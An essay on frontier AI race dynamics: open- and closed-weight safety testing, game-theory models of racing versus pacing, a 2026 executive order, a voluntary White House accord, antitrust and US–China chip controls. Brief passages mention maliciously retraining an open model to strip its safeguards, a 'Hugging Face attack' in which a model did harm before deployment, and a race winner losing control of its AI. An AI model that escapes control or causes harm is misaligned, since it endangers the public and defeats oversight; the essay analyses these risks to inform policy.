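An open-weight developer has more reason to test carefully than a closed one, because it cannot withdraw the model after release. Bengio and colleagues argue that it should run the same tests as a closed developer and also check what the model can do after someone has retrained it to cause harm. OpenAI checked this for gpt-oss by retraining the model in biology and hacking, as an attacker might. It reported that the retrained model did not reach the High level of its safety framework.

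| Model | Weights | Tests before release | Published at launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Closed | Capability tests, red-teaming, outside evaluators | System card |
| gpt-oss | Open | Capability tests, including on a maliciously retrained version | Model card and a paper on the retraining |
| Muse Spark Open | Open | Tests of the most severe risks in Meta's framework | Model card, with a full report to follow |
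| GLM-5.3 | Open | Two weeks of trials with security partners | Scores on hacking tests |

Meta reported that Muse Spark Open met the release thresholds in Meta's framework and had strong safeguards in every category the company measured. Its announcement does not describe tests on a maliciously retrained version of the model. Outsiders would learn more from such tests, because an attacker would remove the safeguards.

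Closed developers publish slightly more about safeguards on average than open-weight developers, but this may be due more to their size and location than to keeping their weights closed. The closed developers that publish the most are large American companies whose regulators and business customers ask for safety reports. OpenAI's tests of its open-weight model gpt-oss were more thorough than the tests several closed developers have published for their own models.

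### "Open" and "safe" as selling points

Lambert describes rapidly growing demand for open models from businesses that want to control the models they use, though these businesses seem to care less about whether a model is strictly open source. Some licences require companies to display the model's name on their products, but Lambert finds that almost nobody complies. Licence terms have not yet determined which models people adopt. Constantin notes that the European AI Act's exemption for open-source models does not cover the most capable ones, so calling a frontier model open source brings its developer little legal relief.

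Meta gains from openness because free models weaken rivals that depend on selling access, and outside programmers improve the software Meta uses. But large companies need a separate licence for Muse Spark Open, which lets Meta seek a share of their revenue. Zuckerberg defends distillation on the principle that "you can learn from anything you can observe", yet Lambert reports that the licence's restrictions also apply to the model's outputs. Businesses therefore cannot be sure they may use those outputs to train other models.

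Publishing weights lets Moonshot and Zhipu reach foreign customers who would not send their data to a Chinese company. The two companies can then sell hosting and support, or charge others for reselling the model. Amazon can profit from Ergo even if nobody pays for the model, because many users will rent Amazon's computers to run it.

Closed developers also benefit commercially from arguments about safety. The controls that keep a dangerous capability from criminals also keep a valuable product from competitors, and a warning that a model is too dangerous to release advertises how capable it is. OpenAI faced suspicion about such commercial motives over GPT-2, as did Anthropic over Mythos. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was also criticising a cheaper rival when he warned about open-weight models with advanced hacking skills days after Zhipu announced GLM-5.3.

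None of these interests makes the arguments wrong, but a buyer can learn more from choices that require a company to give something up. Anthropic gave up sales by restricting Mythos, and OpenAI postponed gpt-oss while Chinese developers were winning users. Meta accepted a slightly lower score for Muse Spark Open in return for more safety training. Zhipu gave up very little by delaying for two weeks, so its delay is weaker evidence of how it would act if caution meant losing customers.

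## Rules and agreements that bind all rivals

Anthropic restricted Mythos and OpenAI slowed Astra, but neither could make its rivals do the same. In Gan's model, restraint by one developer achieves little. If one of three developers cuts capability research from 50% of its computing power to 10%, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 68%. A rule holding all three to 10% would lower it to 52%. Acting alone has less effect because the developer reduces only its own part of the danger, and its rivals cut their research only from 50% to 46%.

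Developers cannot solve this just by agreeing on a slower speed, because each could improve its odds of winning the prize by going a little faster while the others kept to the agreement. A common rule holds only if a developer would lose more than it gained by breaking it, or if each developer expects its rivals to respond to a breach.

### When cooperation pays

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, set out the conditions for cooperation between AI companies. All three were affiliated with OpenAI at the time. In their analysis, a developer cooperates if it maintains an acceptable level of safety work and defects if it doesn't. If it thinks its rival will cooperate with probability p, it should cooperate when

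p × a + (1 − p) × b > p × c + (1 − p) × d

Here a is a developer's payoff if both cooperate, b if it cooperates alone, c if it defects alone and d if both defect. Developers are therefore more likely to cooperate if they trust each other more (higher p), gain more from joint restraint (higher a), lose less when a rival defects (higher b), gain less by defecting alone (lower c) or expect a worse outcome from a race (lower d).

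In the example based on Choi and colleagues' model, when a lone first mover keeps 60% of the market, a developer should wait only if it is at least 62% confident that its rival will wait too. When a lone first mover keeps 70%, the developer does better by releasing early, however much it trusts its rival.

Penalties can make up for a lack of trust between rivals. In the 70% case, suppose that releasing early brings an expected penalty of 1, a tenth of the profit from a safe product. Waiting is then better for a developer that is at least 24% confident its rival will also wait. If the expected penalty is above 1.12, waiting is better whatever the rival does. But if the authorities catch only one breach in five, the actual penalty has to be above 5.6 to have this effect.

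Drug companies also gain from being early, yet they do not generally race to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues think the most likely reason is that regulation, liability and customers make unsafe drugs expensive to sell. Self-regulation has a more mixed record. The American nuclear industry has an organisation that inspects power plants and spreads good practice, and experts generally consider it more successful than a similar programme in the chemical industry. This may be because a government regulator can monitor the nuclear programme and impose real sanctions.

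AI developers may find it harder to trust each other than nuclear operators did. Companies usually build trust over many dealings, and very rapid progress could leave too little time for that. Developers may also disagree about what counts as a breach, since there is no agreed measure of how much safety work is enough.

### Keeping pace with safety research

Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh ask in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* when two developers would slow down without a government forcing them to. In their model, each developer can change its speed at any time, from a complete pause to full speed. Safety research and society's preparations steadily raise a safety threshold, but more slowly than a developer advances at full speed. There is no danger while the more advanced developer is at or below the threshold. Above it, a disaster can happen at any time and permanently end both developers'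 profits. Developers are "pacing" if they advance in step with the threshold and "racing" if they go at full speed.

The outcome depends on how the danger compares with the profit from going faster. Suppose, as an invented example, that developing at full speed raises a developer's own profit by 20% a year and lowers its rival's by 10% a year. The threshold rises at half of full speed, and developers discount future profit at 15% a year. If both race at full speed, each developer's profit grows by 10% a year. If both keep pace with the threshold, it grows by 5% a year without any danger. Racing together therefore adds 5 percentage points of growth, so both developers prefer it if the hazard above the threshold is less than 5% a year.

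The calculation is different for a developer whose rival will race regardless. Slowing to the threshold speed would reduce the developer's own growth by 10 percentage points, so racing remains its best response until the hazard reaches 10%. The table shows the value of each option in years of current profit, calculated with the paper's formulas and assuming a constant hazard above the threshold.

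| Hazard above the threshold (% a year) | Value if both race | Value if both pace | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 12.5 | 10 | Racing only |
| 9 | 7.1 | 10 | Racing or pacing |
| 12 | 5.9 | 10 | Pacing only |

At 3%, both developers would rather race, so they have no reason to agree to slow down. They count only their own profits, not the harm a disaster might do to everyone else, so only an outside rule could slow them down. At 9%, both would be better off pacing, but neither can bring this about by slowing down alone. At 12%, a developer with a lead gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does, so constant racing is no longer an equilibrium.

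In the 9% case, a simple threat can sustain an agreement. Each developer paces as long as the other does, and if one speeds up, both race from then on. Each loses from a race, so neither wants to start one.

An agreement can come too late. If two evenly matched developers are already above the threshold, they have to pause until safety work catches up, and the danger continues during the pause. At a hazard of 9%, a pause longer than about 2.8 years would be worse for them than continuing to race.

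Faster safety research makes pacing easier. If the threshold rose at three quarters of full speed, pacing would give up less growth, and the two cut-offs would fall from 5% and 10% to 2.5% and 5%. This result is more hopeful than Gan's finding that developers respond to extra safety research by racing harder. It may be too hopeful, because the threshold in this model rises at a fixed rate whatever the developers do, but real developers fund much of the safety research themselves and can cut that funding.

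### Hidden models

The threat to race works only if developers notice when a rival speeds up. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* includes a case in which developers see a rival's new model only when the rival deploys it. A developer can then race in secret until it deploys, and keep its lead after its rivals find out.

In the example above, pacing survives a delay of up to about two years if the hazard is 6% a year, but only about five months if the hazard is 5.2%. If the hazard is above 10%, pacing survives any delay. Secrecy therefore does the most damage when the danger is barely large enough to make pacing worthwhile.

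This version probably understates the problem, because it treats a model as harmless until deployment, and the Hugging Face attack showed that a model can do harm before then. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that developers could reveal their internal progress through an outside evaluator, such as METR, working inside the company. That would deter a secret race only if rivals learned roughly what the evaluator saw.

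### Rivals who may never stop

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would join it. "I think so," he replied. Dario Amodei of Anthropic said he would prefer that too, but that an enforceable agreement was very hard to reach. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) start from these remarks and ask why such an agreement is difficult.

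In this model, each of two developers decides when to stop advancing for good. Only advancing creates danger, so the danger ends once both have stopped. If each can see immediately when the other stops, both stop by a definite point, because the first to stop knows that the other will follow. If they find out too slowly, there can also be an equilibrium in which both race forever and disaster is eventually certain.

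Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that each developer fears its rival may be a type that never stops. If the developers have very little trust in each other, both always race. If they have more trust, they can stop together at an agreed moment, though they may also race. If they have still more, a developer does better by stopping first and hoping that its rival follows.

Faster monitoring does not always help. In the paper's numerical example, racing carries a 63% chance of disaster in the first year if the unit of time is a year. The table covers the case where each developer sees only about an 8% chance that its rival would ever be willing to stop.

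| Average time to learn that a rival has stopped | What two developers willing to stop will do |
|---|---|
| Three years | Stop together or race forever |
| One year | Race forever |
| Three months | Probably have one stop first, with at most a 56% chance that both race forever |

If news that a developer has stopped takes three months to reach its rival, the developer can stop first and expect a willing rival to follow soon enough to justify the risk. If the news takes a year, each developer would rather keep going until it has proof that the other has stopped, so neither stops. If it takes three years, waiting for proof is so dangerous that stopping at an agreed time can be better.

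Such low trust can be enough only because the danger in the example is enormous. The result also depends on the assumption that stopping is permanent. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, where developers can speed up again, seeing a rival's models sooner never makes pacing harder. The case for monitoring is still good, but slow monitoring could encourage developers to wait for each other.

### Early access and a forced withdrawal

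On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed an executive order encouraging developers to give the government and some operators of critical infrastructure access to advanced models 30 days before release. Earlier drafts asked for 90 days, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). The order also provides for classified tests of AI models, according to the summary in AGORA's *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (2026).

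Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which became available again on July 1. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but a Lawfare analysis, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), describes the result as licensing in practice.

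A developer that refused to give early access would gain at most 30 days on rivals that agreed. In Gan's model, a month's lead over two equally advanced rivals raises a developer's chance of winning the prize only from 33% to 35%. Anthropic lost 19 days of sales of its best models, and a developer that defied the government might lose more. The threat of having models withdrawn from sale therefore probably influences developers more than the order's voluntary wording does.

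However, developers can rely on a common rule only if they know what it requires and can see that the government applies it equally. In Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), a group of organisations asked the administration in September to publish its framework for reviewing models, arguing that Congress needed to see it while writing its own rules. In early November, The Information reported that the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework. A developer that gives the government 30 days therefore cannot be sure that its rivals face the same terms.

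Early access also does little to slow research. It begins when a model is nearly ready for release, and by then the developer may have been using the model for months to build the next one.

### Calls for a slower pace

On July 28, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools that could "deliberately pace" automated AI development. By mid-September, the letter had 1,386 signatures.

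The letter was not binding, but it showed each company that many people at its rivals wanted the same thing. Askell and colleagues argue that such shared knowledge can be critical for starting cooperation, because companies that wrongly think only they are concerned have no reason to try.

In June, Amodei complained about how slowly governments respond to AI. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he compared the problem to hobbits trying to hurry Treebeard, the slow-moving tree in *The Lord of the Rings*. In September, he called for developers to slow down so that safety research and institutions could catch up. Sam Altman, Hassabis and Elon Musk soon supported him.

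Developers that publicly support a joint slowdown may all be willing to slow down if the others do. But a developer that hoped to keep racing while its rivals slowed down would also have reason to support the idea in public. Outsiders can't tell from these statements which motive a developer has until someone proposes a specific limit and a way to check it.

### The White House accord

On September 29, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the heads of six companies: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. Gan describes the four layers of control that each company agreed to put in place:

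- internal controls that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, in areas such as hacking and biological and chemical threats
- an internal team that makes sure these controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that oversees the results

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. They describe themselves as "committed to doing this", but the accord is voluntary, has no penalties, and does not require companies to publish their audit results. Its text leaves open making the steps law later. Amazon, which made the best American open-weight model, did not sign, and neither did any Chinese developer.

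Gan mainly criticizes the accord for setting no limit on speed. Each developer gains as much as before from getting ahead, so in the model the three still spend half their computing power on capability research. Turning the four layers into law would make them binding but would not change this.

The audits could still make safety work more effective. Suppose they made every month of safety research 25% more productive. If developers kept the same pace, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 63%. But developers would respond by raising capability research from 50% to 61% of their computing power, so the chance would fall only to 66%. For larger improvements, faster racing cancels between a quarter and a third of the benefit.

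Gan's model cannot show whether the accord might help developers later agree on speed, because developers in the model never react to their rivals and so gain nothing from information about them. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, such information can make pacing possible. An auditor who sees a company's internal models could provide this information, but only if the company lets the auditor share some of it with rivals or the government, which the accord doesn't require.

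### Amodei's November proposals

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei outlined legislation for frontier developers. It would require risk assessments, outside testing, and evaluators inside the companies, and it would let the government block risky training. Developers would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

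The waiting period is the part that deals most directly with speed. It applies when a developer starts using a model for its own research, which an agreement about public releases would not cover. If every developer has to wait, none falls behind its rivals by waiting.

Four waits of 90 days would add up to about a year. In Gan's model, a common rule that delays the end of the race by up to 12 months lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 47%. The comparison is rough, because Gan's developers work more slowly throughout the race instead of waiting between AI models. Developers who had to wait might also use the time to prepare their next training run, and would then lose less than 90 days per wait.

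The rule's effect would depend largely on what counts as a "much stronger" model. A developer could avoid the wait by making many small improvements, each below the limit. Basing the rule on total improvement since the last wait would close that loophole, if evaluators could measure it reliably.

### How a breach would come to light

| Measure | What it changes for a developer | How others could detect a breach |
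|---|---|---|
| June order, backed by export controls | It may lose sales if it refuses early access | A release without early access is public, but internal use is not |
| *Pacing the Frontier* | It has slightly more reason to expect restraint from rivals | The letter contains no promise to break |
| White House accord | It faces more scrutiny of its safety work but gains as much from speed | The auditor or board committee may notice, but need not tell the public |
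| Amodei's proposed law | It gains less from speed and may have to stop risky training | Evaluators inside the company could see internal models |

Developers could be tempted to break a common rule. In Gan's model, a developer that secretly got three months ahead of two otherwise equal rivals would raise its chance of winning the prize from 33.3% to 38.5%.

A limit on computing power for capability research would be hard to check because safety research uses the same chips, and a developer could label capability work as safety work. A waiting period for a particular model would be easier to check, because an evaluator would only need to find out whether researchers were using the model. A developer might still hide a model from the evaluator, but would have difficulty hiding it from the employees who trained it. The dispute over OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers may make such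 employees less willing to talk.

### Antitrust law

Rivals that agree to delay their products may be breaking the law, even if their reason is safety. Antitrust law protects competition because it usually benefits customers. A price war, for example, hurts companies but helps customers, so the law forbids companies from agreeing to end it. Askell and colleagues argue that a race to the bottom on safety is different because it harms the public as well as the companies. Developers could agree on a minimum level of safety work and continue to compete on everything else.

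The legal position is less certain. Gan cites Justice Department guidance that the authorities judge qualifying research ventures and standard-setting by a "rule of reason", weighing their benefits against the harm to competition instead of treating them as automatically illegal. Gan also cites a warning from the law firm Crowell & Moring that regular meetings between the accord's signatories may raise antitrust concerns.

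An agreement on how to test for help with biological weapons is probably legally safer than an agreement on how quickly to improve models, since slower improvement deprives customers of better products. The private agreement that would do most to slow the race is therefore the riskiest legally. Legislation largely avoids this problem, because a company that obeys a law limiting how quickly it improves its models has not conspired with its rivals. American law also generally lets competitors lobby together for a new law.

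### Protection for incumbents

According to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026), David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that companies use rules to protect themselves. In Verasight's poll, 43% of Americans also thought AI companies proposed rules mainly for their own benefit.

The concern is reasonable, because compliance costs often fall hardest on small companies. Anthropic would take in enough revenue to cover a $10 million audit in little more than an hour, but the same audit could use up much of a start-up's budget. A rule that slowed everyone equally would also preserve the current leaders' advantage.

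A developer can benefit from a rule that also protects the public, as Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues point out, so it is more useful to ask whom the rule slows down than whether a developer benefits. In the pacing equilibrium of *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a developer that is behind goes at full speed until it catches up, while a leader that is close enough to the safety threshold slows down or waits. This narrows the lead instead of protecting it. A law could have a similar effect if it applied only to the most capable models and left smaller developers alone. Amodei's proposals are for frontier developers, so their effect would depend on where Congress set the cutoff and whether it rose as the frontier advanced.

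Helping smaller developers catch up could intensify the race. In Gan's model, each developer races harder when there are more developers at the frontier. Economists disagree about how general this effect is, but a policy that aims both to slow the race and to open it to newcomers may have to give up some of one goal to achieve the other.

### Competition with China

A law that slowed only American developers would leave Chinese ones free to continue. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) set out the case for racing before arguing against it. Supporters of racing assume that AGI is possible soon and that whoever controls it first could dominate everyone else. They also assume that a country's security depends on who controls it first, and that a rival is already racing or soon will be.

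Under these assumptions, two countries face a prisoner's dilemma. In Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's example, each country gets a payoff of 3 if neither races and 2 if both do. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Whatever the other does, each country does better by racing.

They reply that racing is much more dangerous than its supporters admit, even for the winner. The winner could lose control of its AI, and a country that expected a permanent defeat might start a war to prevent it. They also doubt that coming first would bring complete domination, and argue that deterrence and cooperation can influence whether the other country races.

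Only the order of the numbers in their example matters, but changing one of them shows the limits of this reply. Suppose the extra danger lowers the payoff from racing alone from 4 to 2.5. A country would then do best to hold back if the other did, but it would still do best to race if the other raced. Holding back would therefore make sense only if the country were at least 80% confident that the other would too. This is a stronger argument for seeking an agreement that both sides can check than for slowing down alone.

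American developers may have little time to spare, since their public models are only two to three months ahead of Moonshot's. Amodei's waiting period would apply to internal models, where the lead is probably longer, but it would eventually delay public models too.

Chip controls can slow Chinese developers without their agreement. Since November 19, the United States has required licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The Business Times's *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites unnamed sources who say Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access entirely. Licensing depends on data-centre operators knowing who their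 customers are, and a Chinese company could try to conceal its identity by using a foreign one.

A longer lead would make it easier for American developers to slow down, but it would not make them do so, because they would still be racing each other. The controls could also make an agreement with China harder to reach. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum count trying to slow a competitor as part of a racing strategy, and Chinese officials could reasonably see the controls as part of one.

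Any agreement between the two countries would need its own way to detect and punish cheating, since neither government is likely to let the other's evaluators into its best laboratories. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* mentions proposals to deter cheating by threatening to sabotage or destroy a rival's data centres. This could work without much trust between the governments, but one that acted on mistaken intelligence might start the conflict the agreement was meant to prevent. Reliable ways to check how a country uses its chips, without exposing its secrets, would make both a false accusation and a hidden race less likely.
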